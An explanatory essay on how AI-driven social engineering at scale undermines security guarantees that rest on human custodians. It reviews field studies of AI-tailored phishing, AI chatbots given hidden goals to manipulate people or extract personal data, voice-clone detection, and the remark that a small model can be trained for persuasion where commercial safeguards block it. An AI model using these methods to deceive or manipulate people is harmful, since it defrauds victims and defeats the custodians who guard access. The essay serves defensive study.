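# Which security guarantees fail when attackers can socially engineer at scale

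## What does a security guarantee rest on?

Some security guarantees hold because an attacker would have to finish a computation that no existing machine could complete in a lifetime. Others hold because a person refuses a false request, as when a help-desk agent declines to reset a stranger's password or a code reviewer rejects a suspicious change. Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring such a person into a harmful action instead of breaking the technology. A convincing deception used to take hours of human work for each victim, but AI systems can now do much of that work. Anyone who relies on a protected system, whether a bank account, a company's source code or the switch that stops an AI model, therefore has reason to ask which guarantees would still hold if attackers could convincingly deceive large numbers of people.

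A custodian is a person, or a software agent acting for one, whose decision can grant, restore, block or revoke access. Phishing is sending deceptive messages to many people. Spear phishing tailors the message to one recipient, and vishing is deception by telephone. A pretext is the false story that makes a request look legitimate.

### Property, attacker, assumptions

Cryptographers state guarantees the most strictly. Katz and Lindell, in *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, call a scheme secure if "no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break". For encryption, they require that an attacker cannot compute any function of the message from its encrypted form. An attacker who intercepts an encrypted employment contract, for example, cannot learn even whether the salary is above $100,000. Weaker definitions let insecure schemes pass. Their students usually begin by saying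 that encryption is secure if nobody can find the key, but a scheme that ignores the key and outputs the message unencrypted would meet that definition. Requiring that nobody can recover the whole message is better, but still allows a scheme that reveals 90% of the contract, including the salary.

A security definition must also specify what the attacker can do. Some attackers can only eavesdrop, while others can also obtain encryptions of messages they choose, and both have limited computing time. The definition assumes nothing about the attacker's strategy within those limits. The guarantee also rests on assumptions, because mathematicians cannot prove most modern schemes secure outright. They instead prove that a scheme is secure if a certain problem is hard to solve.

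A security guarantee is a claim that a stated property holds against a stated attacker, provided stated assumptions are true. The assumptions that cause trouble are often about the world outside the mathematics. *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* (2024) points out that an attacker may be able to violate a property of the real system even though the same property holds in the model. For example, a proof about an encryption scheme normally doesn't model a help desk that an attacker could deceive.

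### Four supports

When people call a system mathematically secure, they usually mean that it rests on computational hardness. This support is very strong, but it is still an assumption. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always been there. They do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards institute NIST, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to such cryptography by the first half of 2027. This is roughly how computational hardness ought to fail, with someone refuting a precisely stated assumption and engineers replacing the part that depended on it.

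A security guarantee also depends on correct implementation, because a sound algorithm does not protect a program that has a bug in it. Some properties of an implementation can be proved too. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) surveys work with proof assistants, programs that check every step of a mathematical argument. Researchers have used one to show that seL4, the core of an operating system, stops untrusted programs from corrupting trusted ones and lets information flow only through permitted channels. Others have proved key properties of Cedar, the language in which Amazon Web Services customers write access rules. However, Barthe notes documented cases in which a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, failed to preserve a security property. A proof that software applies its access rules correctly also does not show whether the administrator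 who granted someone access had been talking to the right person.

Physical barriers include locked rooms, safes and tamper-resistant chips. Katz and Lindell describe encryption schemes that were proven secure and then put on smart cards. Attackers worked out the key by measuring how the card's power consumption fluctuated while it ran. The proofs were valid but did not cover attackers who could take such measurements. Banks kept their most important keys in a security module, in effect a PC in a safe. In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson writes that people could often cut or drill through the enclosure, and that he had once helped a bank do so after it lost the physical key.

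Finally, a security guarantee can rest on a custodian's judgement. The banks Anderson describes relied on it when they installed the key for a cash machine. Two officials were each supposed to carry one printed half of the key to the branch and type it in, so that nobody held both halves. In practice, the branch managers were happy to give both halves to the maintenance engineer. They did not like standing around while he worked, and many of the older ones thought using a keyboard was beneath them.

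This fourth support is hard to put into Katz and Lindell's form, because nobody can specify the power an attacker would need to persuade a tired agent, or prove that no better pretext exists. A defender can at most measure how often particular pretexts fool particular people, and that rate may change when the pretexts improve.

### One login, taken apart

Most real systems use all four supports at once, and an ordinary employee account is enough to see how they combine.

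Suppose the employee logs in with a password. A well-run server stores the password only as the output of a function that is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse, so a thief who copies the database still has to guess. If the password is long and random enough, this protection rests on hardness. But the employee also has to decide at every login whether the page asking for the password is the real one, and typing it into a convincing copy gives it to the attacker. A passkey removes that decision because the employee's device holds a secret key and responds only to the genuine site. The login then rests on hardness, on the software of the device and browser, and on the physical security of the device.

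After the employee logs in, the server issues a session token, a long random string that the browser sends with every later request so that the employee doesn't have to log in again. The token is practically impossible to guess, but anyone who copies it can use it to get the employee's access. Its safety depends on how the browser and laptop are implemented, and to some degree on the employee's judgement about what to install.

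When the employee gets a new phone, the company must enrol it by recording the new device's key as belonging to this person. The cryptography can show that a particular device holds a particular key, but not whose device it is. Either the employee, by approving a prompt on an old device, or an administrator has to confirm that.

Finally, the employee loses the phone and rings the help desk. An agent asks some questions, decides that the caller is genuine, removes the old passkey and lets the caller enrol a new one. This is a recovery path, a procedure that restores access without the normal credential. Every company needs one because people lose phones. Unless the agent has another check, the decision depends entirely on their judgement.

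An attacker has to get past every obstacle on a path, so the obstacles on that path add up. But the attacker needs only one path and can choose the cheapest, so if getting in by path *i* costs *c*ᵢ, breaking into the account costs the smallest of the *c*ᵢ. A company that replaces passwords with passkeys may raise one of these costs from a few dollars to an astronomical sum, but if an afternoon of phone calls still gets a reset, an attacker needs only to make those calls. A well-known security textbook calls this the principle of easiest penetration.

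### Counting the people as part of the system

Carl Ellison, a security researcher, proposed extending the idea of a network protocol to include people as well as computers. He calls the extended protocol a ceremony, according to the abstract reproduced in Shostack + Friends' *Ceremony Design and Analysis* (2007). Its communication links include screens, conversations and the handing over of physical objects that carry data. A ceremony therefore includes telephone calls, which engineers have tended to leave out of the protocol and treat as a matter for training or policy. Ellison concludes that engineers can design and analyse ceremonies with much the same methods they use for network protocols.

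The idea is practical at the help desk. The caller sends the agent some messages (a name, an employee number, a date of birth), the agent checks them, and the agent then sends a command to the company's directory. A protocol designer would ask who else could have produced those messages. If anyone who has seen a leaked personnel file could have, the procedure is broken as designed, and an agent who follows it perfectly will still let the attacker in. The analogy is imperfect because a human node, unlike a computer, may skip the designer's steps to be helpful, as the branch managers did.

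Anderson had already shown that much of the trouble lay outside the mathematics. In the early 1990s, British banks insisted that their cash machines were infallible and that customers who complained of "phantom withdrawals" were lying or mistaken. Lawyers for hundreds of those customers hired Anderson, who interviewed former bank employees and criminals, studied victims' statements and searched the literature. The banks had aimed to make systematic fraud impossible unless at least two staff members colluded. Most seem to have fallen short, for mundane reasons. One clerk issued himself an extra card on a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200. One bank printed in its branch manual a fourteen-digit test sequence that made a machine pay out ten banknotes. Another had required two people to control unissued cards and PINs, but a manager abolished the rule to cut costs, and losses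 then rose tenfold.

The codes were not especially strong. Anderson cites a Canadian estimate that searching for one of the keys shared between banks would cost about £30,000 in specialist computer time, which organised crime could easily afford. Yet most frauds came from implementation errors and management failures, which were cheaper to exploit.

His evidence is slanted because he was working for the plaintiffs and could study only frauds that somebody had noticed. Many of the thieves in his cases were also insiders or opportunists who had no need to deceive a custodian. The cases do show that deployed systems failed mostly outside the cryptography, but whether deception would become the main method of attack depended on how much it cost attackers.

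### Why most people were never targeted

Weakest-path reasoning alone predicts far more harm than occurs. Most people neglect most precautions, and most of those people are fine. Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research explained why in several papers.

The usual threat model has one defender and one attacker who keeps trying until something works. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley observes that two billion internet users cannot each have such an attacker, because there are far fewer than two billion attackers. Most attackers want money, so their average gain per attack must exceed their average cost, E{G} > C. Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to the cost, as with a bulk phishing email. An attack is not scalable if its cost rises in proportion to the number attacked, C(N) ∝ N. He puts well-researched spear phishing in this second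 group because someone has to research every target, though it succeeds more often per message.

Attackers therefore had to choose between reach and quality. An attacker who pays for labour on each victim needs victims worth more than average, and few people are. Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), points out that fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, so a targeted attacker does best to ignore nearly everyone. Dinei Florêncio and Herley note in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) that knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield.

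Attackers also waste effort on people who yield nothing, which is the central problem in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012). Suppose one person in 10,000 would be a profitable victim and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts to break even. The attacker must then find some visible feature that is about 500 times more common among profitable victims than among everybody else. Even a successful break-in may not earn the attacker anything, because banks can reverse most transfers.

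So a flawed help-desk procedure could go unexploited for years because attacking it cost too much to be profitable, though nobody listed that cost as an assumption. Herley acknowledged that if attacks cost nothing, the need for profit would constrain no one and defenders would again have to block everything. He thought the cost would never reach zero and called it the main brake on attackers. He also limited his argument to people who attack for profit. A spy or saboteur may spend weeks on one custodian without expecting any revenue, so these economics never did much to protect the few people who guard something of great strategic value.

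### The claim that AI ends the trade-off

*The End of Trust* (Zafar, Nemecek and Ayday, 2026) argues that attackers no longer face Herley's choice, which it calls the fidelity-scale trade-off. Fidelity means how convincing a deception is. In the paper's account, an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks without continuous human supervision, can gather public information about a target, build a profile, invent a suitable persona, hold the conversation and extract money or access. It uses what it learns from each attempt to improve the next. The cost of adding a target approaches zero while the quality stays high, so every employee with any useful access becomes worth attacking.

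Awareness courses teach staff to look for bad grammar, generic greetings and odd formatting. Zafar and colleagues regard these flaws as symptoms of cheap mass production that disappear once well-made messages are cheap too. They apply similar reasoning to the out-of-band check, in which a custodian confirms a request through a separate channel that the requester did not supply, such as a phone number already on file. They think such checks worked because beating them cost more than most attackers could expect to gain.

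This is an argument, not an experiment, but its premise about cost has some support. O'Neill and Heiding (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Social Engineering Will Reshape the Cyber Threat Landscape*, estimate that automation may cut the cost of spear phishing by up to 99% at scale. If all of C fell by 99% and the success rate held, targets worth a hundredth as much would become profitable. They also suggest why AI should become capable of deception early. A false email, unlike a guessed password, need only be close enough, because readers fill in the gaps. Their related claim that models struggle with precise work has dated badly, as the cryptographic findings of December 2026 show. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) describes the consequence for smaller firms, which automated campaigns can catch even though no one would have singled them out. It places the immediate danger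 in scale and credibility, not necessarily in AI that carries out a whole intrusion alone.

There are reasons to doubt the strong version. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) finds that unrealistic personas, delays in conversation and lack of access to working email and telephone infrastructure still limit fraud by AI agents. Herley's C also included the cost of turning access into money, and better-written messages do not stop banks from reversing transfers. "Approaches zero" is best read as a claim about the labour of deceiving, which was the largest cost of targeted attacks but not the only one. Even that claim is a hypothesis, which holds only if AI-written deception works about as well as a skilled human's, costs far less, and gets past people who are trying to spot it.

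### What many attempts do to a small chance

Scale would matter even if each attempt usually failed. Suppose an attacker approaches *n* custodians, any one of whom could let the attacker in, and each falls for it with probability *p*, independently of the rest. One custodian holds out with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them hold out with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

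1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing Using Large Language Models*, a paper at the 2026 USENIX Security Symposium, reports click rates of *p* = 0.039 and *p* = 0.10. In a team of 20, the chance that at least one person clicks is 1 − 0.961²⁰, or about 55%, at the lower rate and 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, at the higher rate. Training that halved the higher rate to 5% would be a fine result for any one employee, but the chance that someone on the team clicks would still be about 64%.

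Independence is a simplification. One suspicious employee may warn the other nineteen, which helps the defender. Or a pretext may suit the whole team's circumstances, so that it fools many of them on some days and nobody on others. For the same average *p*, this correlation makes at least one success less likely than the formula gives, but several successes at once more likely. An attacker is then more likely to defeat a quorum, a rule that an action needs approval from at least *k* of *n* custodians.

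A click also leads to a compromise only if the employee then types a password, approves a prompt or runs a file, and the account gives access to something the attacker wants. If only a fraction *q* of clicks end that way, the formula should use *pq* instead of *p*. With *p* = 0.10 and an illustrative *q* of 0.20, the team's 88% falls to about 33%. Technical controls can greatly reduce *q*, as a passkey that won't work on a fake site does for password theft. They help much less when the attacker wants the custodian's own approval.

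## How much more effective does AI make phishing and persuasion?

The click rates used above for the team of 20 come from *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues. They sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, and compared AI-written messages with a human expert's on success and cost. This is the best field evidence so far, because real staff received the emails at work and the expert worked under the same conditions as the AI.

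### 7,741 university employees

The researchers started with only email addresses. Their program searched the web for each address and passed the first five results to small language models running on the researchers' own hardware. The models picked out the information about the recipient, wrote a short profile, chose a plausible sender from a list of invented ones and wrote the email.

The search found information on 4,010 people, and 3,310 of them received emails tailored by AI. Another 100 received emails written by a senior researcher with expertise in phishing, who used the same information and the same invented senders. The researcher had five minutes to read about each person and two minutes to write. Everyone else received a generic message, either a human-written password notice or an AI-written invitation to a staff survey.

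| Type of mail | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, all recipients | 3,653 | 144 | 3.9% |
| Generic, only recipients with public information | 547 | 32 | 5.9% |
| Tailored by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Tailored by a human expert | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues give 10.0% for AI-tailored mail because they divided those clicks by mails sent. The table divides by mails delivered throughout.

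AI made little difference to generic phishing emails. The AI-written invitation drew clicks from 3.7% of recipients and the human-written notice from 4.1%. Fluent prose alone did not help the attacker, and the gain came from tailoring emails to their recipients.

The researchers conclude that AI tailoring almost triples the click rate. That is probably too high, because most of the generic mail went to people about whom the search had found nothing, and those people clicked less, perhaps because they hold different jobs or no longer use the account. The researchers also sent generic mail to 600 people who did have public information, and 5.9% of those who received it clicked. Compared with that group, AI tailoring multiplied the click rate by about 1.8, although the sample is small enough that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.25 to 2.5. The human expert multiplied it by about four.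 Only 99 hand-tailored mails were delivered, so the expert's true click rate could be anywhere from 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above the AI's rate.

The researchers were surprised that the third of recipients with the most public information clicked least, at 6.3%, against 12.7% and 12.1% for the other two thirds. When they compared the wording of profiles and mails, they found that the models handled long inputs badly, paraphrasing, dropping concrete facts and drifting off the subject. The mail therefore became vaguer as the material got richer. This looks like a weakness of small models, so the lower click rate among people with long public records may not last. In an informal trial with consenting colleagues, ChatGPT wrote better profiles than the local models did.

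A week before the first email, the university told everyone that a phishing exercise was coming and asked them to delete anything suspicious, which held the click rates down. The university also exempted the researchers' server from its spam filter. This would have raised the click rates, but the effect may have been small, since the filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 messages when the researchers exposed it to their attacks. The experiment stopped at the click, so it does not show how many people would have gone on to type a password.

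### What a click costs

The team spent $20 on web searches and ran a graphics processor for about 50 hours, which would cost roughly $100 to rent. The total is about $120 for 4,010 mails, or about 3 cents each. If a mail costs *c* and a fraction *p* of recipients click, each click costs *c*/*p*, which here is $0.03/0.10, or about 30 cents.

The human expert needed 700 minutes to write 100 emails and got 24 clicks, one for every 29 minutes of work. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues) models the economics of phishing with two hourly wages, the US average of $34.55 and the global average of $2.25. Each click on the expert's emails costs about $17 at the US wage and about $1.10 at the global wage. AI therefore cuts the cost per click more than fiftyfold for an attacker who would otherwise pay US wages, which is close to the 99%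 saving that O'Neill and Heiding estimated. For an attacker who can hire at the global wage, the saving is less than fourfold.

The 30 cents excludes the cost of sender domains and of building the tool. Spam filters start blocking overused domains, so attackers have to keep buying new ones, which Heiding and colleagues put at about a cent per mail. They also estimate that building an automated phishing tool takes 260 hours of an engineer's time, or $16,120. That would add $49 to the cost of each of the 330 clicks at Braunschweig, but 16 cents per click in a campaign of a million mails with the same success rate. This fixed cost is one reason automation favours large campaigns.

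The biggest omission is how often a click yields something of value to the attacker. Heiding and colleagues could find no credible estimate, so they borrowed conversion rates from legitimate online marketing, with a median of 2.35% and a range from 0.6% to 7.9%. They set the payoff at $136 per victim. At 30 cents a click, each paying victim would cost about $13 to find at the median conversion rate and about $50 at the lowest, so the attack is profitable on those assumptions. Their own model also includes the cost of the attacker's time and the tool. In that model, a campaign breaks even at 9,878 targets with the median conversion rate and at 45,860 with the lowest.

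The headline estimate that AI raises the profitability of large campaigns by up to 50 times rests on the same borrowed rates. It assumes that people hand over passwords about as often as they buy groceries online, which nobody has shown. The model also provides little information about attackers who want a custodian's approval rather than a $136 payoff.

### Why a smaller trial found 54%

Heiding and colleagues also ran an experiment and found click rates several times higher. They divided 101 people into four groups. The share who clicked was 12% for ordinary phishing mail, 54% for mail written by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI mail, and 56% for AI mail that a human had checked and sometimes edited.

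Much of the difference comes from who took part. Participants in the smaller trial had answered flyers and emails around universities in return for a $5 gift card or a donation, and they expected "targeted marketing emails". The Braunschweig staff had not volunteered, and they expected phishing. As a rough measure of this effect, generic emails had a click rate of 12% in the smaller trial and 3.9% at Braunschweig. People in the smaller trial were apparently about three times as likely to click even without AI.

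The AI's task was also easier because participants had stated their affiliation and field when they signed up, which helped the software find the right person. Of its profiles, 88% were accurate and sufficiently detailed. The software used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, commercial models from 2024 that were much larger than those running on the Braunschweig team's hardware. Each group had about 25 people, so chance could have changed the results substantially. A 95% confidence interval for the automated mail runs from about 35% to 71%.

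The trial in which AI tied with human experts compared individually tailored AI emails with a good human template. The experts wrote one message about a cross-disciplinary research project, designed to appeal to many kinds of academics, while the AI wrote a separate email for each person. A formatting fault in 11 of the 24 expert emails also complicates the comparison, because 72% of the people who received the faulty version clicked, compared with five of the other 13. At Braunschweig, the human tailored every message and won clearly. The two results are compatible, since AI can match a skilled person's general-purpose message for about four cents, but small models cannot yet match a skilled person who studies each target.

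Larger models may well close that gap. Heiding and colleagues judged that 71% of their AI mails from 2024 needed no changes, compared with 25% in an earlier study from 2023. Human checking added nearly three minutes per message and no clear benefit. Czybik and colleagues treat their expert's 24.2% as an upper bound on what better models could achieve, but there is little reason to think it is one, because the expert had only seven minutes per person. Heiding and colleagues took 34 minutes per target when they researched and wrote to four targets by hand, with as much detail as their software gathered. A model that can read everything about a target in seconds would not face the expert's time constraint.

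### When personal detail backfires

Tailoring works by making a pretext fit the target, but each added detail can be wrong. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Brigham Young University, asked 180 American workers to judge phishing emails that GPT-4o had written about their own jobs. The participants knew the emails were fake. The least personal version named only the workplace. More personal versions added the person's name and job title, then their responsibilities, and finally a co-worker and a shared project.

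The share of people who said they would open the link rose from 31.9% for the least detailed emails to 43.0% for the most detailed. Nearly all the statistical evidence for an effect comes from the last step, which added a co-worker and a project. Adding a name and job title, or a list of duties, made no clear difference to whether people said they would click.

The participants' explanations show how a wrong detail can make a message less convincing. One rejected a message about collecting lesson plans because "I don't do lesson plans". Another pointed out that the organisation had no events team. The wrong channel was even more damaging than a wrong fact. Of 62 comments about the medium, 58 counted against the message, typically because a colleague would have used Teams or the telephone. A company can use this to its advantage by always sending approvals through one system, so that a request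 arriving any other way looks odd however well the attacker has researched it.

The survey also found that, among people who did not intend to click, the share who would report the mail fell from 37% to 28% as the detail increased, while the share who would delete it rose from 14% to 20%. If well-tailored mail makes people delete it without reporting it, the attacker gets more tries before anyone reports the attack.

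*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) found a similar pattern in 35 emails that AI wrote using social media data. Readers were less suspicious of emails they found more personal, with a rank correlation of −0.49. Both this study and the Brigham Young results measure opinions of emails in a study, and neither predicts click rates in real inboxes. But they help explain the Braunschweig puzzle, because the small models used material less precisely when they had more of it, and vague detail was one of the things that made the American workers suspicious.

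### Persuasion in conversation

A phishing email has one chance to work, but an attacker in a conversation can answer doubts and build trust. This used to require a person's full attention. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied romance-baiting, in which scammers befriend someone over weeks and then steer them into a fake investment. For seven days, 22 people exchanged text messages with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI agent persuaded 46% of participants, and the human partners persuaded 18%.

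With 22 participants, 46% is about ten people for the agent, against four for the human partners. The partners also recommended different apps, a productivity app from the agent and a puzzle from the humans, so some participants may have preferred the productivity app itself. The human partners were university employees with six hours of training, while a real scammer has months of practice. The result is suggestive, but 46% is not a reliable estimate of the success rate of AI scams. Stronger evidence is that participants sent the agent 70% to 80% of all their messages. Several described it as a good listener, and one called the experience "almost addictive".

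The same researchers interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, many of whom had been trafficked and forced to work there. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people interviewed from then on said that operators used ChatGPT daily, mainly to polish, translate and draft messages. Nobody described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. The main obstacle to full automation was that forced labour still cost less than access to a model. This fits the arithmetic on wages, which shows that automation most benefits attackers who could not otherwise afford the labour. Managers also kept the final stage, in which the victim hands over money, for their most skilled human staff.

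Extracting information may be easier than extracting money. King's College London's *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) describes a trial in which 502 people talked to chatbots, some of which had secret instructions to collect personal data. The malicious chatbots got people to reveal up to 12.5 times more. The most effective ones offered sympathy, told relatable stories and promised confidentiality, and their users saw little risk to their privacy. The 12.5 figure is the most extreme result in the underlying paper, *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025), and each group had only 40 to 45 participants. Still, the researchers used ordinary Mistral and Llama models that anyone can download, and many help desks ask callers for personal details.

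Those participants had no particular reason to keep quiet, but custodians do, so another set of experiments is more relevant. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), a talk about research at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes games in which 16,000 people talked to AI systems that tried to get secret information out of them. The players had an incentive to share nothing if their partner was an AI. Gausen called the systems "superhuman" at this task, but the talk gave no success rates, and AISI does not appear to have published a paper on the games. It is hard to tell what "superhuman" means here without knowing what the secrets were worth to the players or how well human questioners did.

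Research on persuasion in general has much larger samples and is better documented. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* summarises three experiments in which 19 models argued about politics with more than 76,000 people. Personalising the arguments added less than one percentage point to their effect. Including many checkable claims helped far more, but the most persuasive models also made more false claims. Personalisation probably matters more in phishing because a pretext has to fit the recipient's working day, whereas a political argument can work equally well for everyone.

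AISI also found that special training could make a small, freely available model as persuasive as much larger ones. An attacker who cannot get past the safeguards on a leading commercial model may therefore still get much of its persuasive power by training a small one.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which people talked by text with an AI or a human persuader, without knowing which, and the AI was more persuasive. The researchers blocked copying and pasting so that the human persuaders could not use AI-written arguments. They also stopped the human persuaders from typing while waiting for a reply, which may have slowed them down.

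None of this gives a single number for how persuasive AI is, and there may not be one. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of pushing them towards one option, while others read cards that argued for one side. The model's influence relative to the cards was greatest on investment choices, smaller on public policy and smallest on health supplements. In one version of the health study, the model did worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing leanings. Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

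Some of the variation may come from the experiment itself, since the health cards were unusually convincing and participants found the model repetitive on that subject. Either way, a success rate from one country and topic is a poor predictor of the rate in another, and a worse one for a help desk or control room.

### Can training make up the difference?

Most organisations respond to phishing by training their staff. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment that sent ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, an American healthcare provider. It found no significant relationship between annual security training and falling for the emails, and training people immediately after they fell for one had little effect.

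The benefit given in the title of Heise's *Improvement of only 1.7 percent* is too small to offset the gain from AI, even on the more generous reading that it means percentage points. At Braunschweig, tailoring raised the click rate among comparable people by about 4.5 points.

Part of the problem with phishing training is that hardly anyone pays attention to it. Two of the San Diego researchers, Dameff and Mirian (2025), include this among their lessons in *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*. They also stress how much depends on the lure. Employees who completed interactive lessons did better, according to the University of Chicago's *New study reveals gaps in common types of cybersecurity training*. But people who finish a lesson are likely to be more careful anyway, so the lesson may not be why they did better.

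*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) followed employees through a year of continuous mandatory training with more than 13,000 test emails, and its results are more favourable to training. Its baseline was a round of emails sent in January, before the training began. Each later round used a different template, so changes in the emails' difficulty may account for some of the change in behaviour. The San Diego trial deserves more weight because it used random assignment.

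The content of the training may matter as well. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a study of how much simulated campaigns can achieve, reviews a 2017 experiment with 355 university students and staff. Ten days after the training, people who had done mindfulness exercises were less susceptible to phishing than those who had learned a set of rules or had no training. This is one small study from before AI-written phishing, but a habit of pausing would plausibly stay useful longer than a list of warning signs.

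Pressure, like bad grammar, seems to be becoming a less reliable warning sign. In the Brigham Young survey, urgency made a message more convincing about as often as it raised suspicion (43 comments against 39). In DeepMind's research, telling Gemini to use manipulative tactics raised the share of its replies that contained them from 8.8% to 30.3%, but often didn't change what people did. Appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less success. An employee who has learned to distrust threats and deadlines may be less wary when an attacker posing as a calm, well-informed colleague asks for something routine.

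Software may do better than training here. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge 381 emails, and it recognised about 97% of the phishing, including every AI-written message, at a cost of $3 to $9 per thousand emails, depending on the model. It raised no false alarms, but only 18 of the emails were legitimate. That result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 15%, which would make a filter unusable in a busy office. The approach is promising enough to test properly on ordinary mail.

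### The custodians nobody has tested

These experiments tested university staff, hospital employees, students and paid online participants. No published trial has measured how often an AI deceives trained staff who control critical systems, such as a duty engineer who can shut down a data centre or an administrator who holds a signing key. Running one would be awkward, because the institution would have to let researchers attack staff in its most sensitive roles and then publish the result.

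Custodians might do better than the 10% at Braunschweig, because they are few, they expect attacks, and a good procedure may tell them to refuse an unusual request whatever the story behind it. But expertise may help less than expected. *Are You Sure?* (2026) tested 303 people on deception that reached them through an AI agent they were using, and only 2.7% correctly identified it. Experts in the subject at hand were more susceptible than others, perhaps because they trusted their own judgement too much or checked less when the work was familiar. None of the mail experiments imitated an attacker who spends weeks on one custodian.

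The models tested are also out of date. The Braunschweig emails came from models small enough to run on a single graphics card, the 54% result came from 2024 models, and the romance-baiting agent relied mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025. Gemini 3 Pro is more recent but no longer among the strongest. No field experiment on phishing has used the best models of late 2026, and the email and chat studies leave out cloned voices and faces.

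How much a stronger model would matter depends on whose click the attacker needs. Suppose AI matched the Braunschweig expert, raising the click rate from 10% to 24%. If a click from anyone on a team of 20 is enough, the chance of getting at least one would rise from 88% to over 99%, which hardly changes the defender's position. But if the attacker needs one specific person to click, the chance of success would more than double.

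## Can people still tell a colleague from an AI impersonator?

An employee who doubts an email may phone the sender or join a video call, so it matters whether the employee would notice an impostor on the call.

Judging whether a voice is synthetic is different from judging whose voice it is. Studies of audio deepfakes, meaning AI-generated speech intended to pass as a real person's, often merge the two judgements, and most measure only whether people can spot synthetic speech. A custodian on the telephone relies mainly on identity. If a caller says she is Anna from accounts and sounds like her, the custodian may never wonder whether a computer produced the voice. Knowing whether the voice is synthetic would not prove who is calling, because a human impostor has a real voice and an honest caller may use a synthetic one. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine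 and colleagues, 2025) mentions people who have lost the ability to speak and use a synthetic copy of their own voice.

### Does the voice belong to Anna?

*People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) tested the two judgements separately. The researchers used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people, giving it only two recorded responses from each. They then played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether both clips came from the same person. They did not mention that some voices were synthetic, so the listeners were in much the same position as an unsuspecting custodian.

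The median listener said "same person" every time when both clips were real and came from one person, and 83% of the time when one clip was a clone of the voice in the other. The median was 11% for two different people with similar voices, so listeners were not calling every pair a match. Another 300 people heard single clips and tried to say which were AI-generated. They knew what to listen for and had heard examples, but they recognised only 61% of the clones and called about a third of the real voices AI.

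The identity results give a rough idea of how much a familiar-sounding voice is worth as evidence. The relevant quantity is a ratio:

P(sounds like Anna | it is Anna) / P(sounds like Anna | it is an impostor)

The medians give a ratio of 100/11, or about 9, for a human impostor who happens to sound similar, so the voice is useful evidence. For a clone, the ratio is 100/83, or about 1.2, where 1 would mean the voice provided no evidence.

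These listeners were comparing strangers' voices, and someone who has worked with Anna for years might do better, but the little evidence on familiar voices is not reassuring. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that cloned a university professor's voice. Listeners who knew the professor recognised the clone only 37% of the time, although they could also answer "no idea", so this figure is not directly comparable with the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

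A help-desk agent in a large company may never have heard the caller before and so has no voice to compare with. Even someone who remembers the caller's voice well can't fully rely on that memory. In *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a voice is not fixed like a fingerprint, because the same person sounds different depending on mood, health, speaking style and recording equipment. A colleague with a cold on a bad line might sound less like herself than a good clone does.

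### More suspicious, but no better at spotting fakes

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports the largest listening study so far. In an online game, 1,768 people made 35,532 judgements about whether a clip was real or fake. The fakes came from 138 voice systems. The researchers compared the results with those of a similar 2021 game, which had 472 players and 13 systems.

| | 2021 | 2026 |
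|---|---|---|
| Fake clips correctly called fake | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Genuine clips correctly called genuine | 72.7% | 64.1% |

Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at hearing the flaws in synthetic speech and have instead come to distrust genuine speech. The figures suggest that people have also become worse at telling the two apart. Listeners who had merely become more suspicious would have caught more fakes as well as rejecting more genuine clips, but these players caught slightly fewer. Psychologists separate ability from suspicion with the measure

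*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

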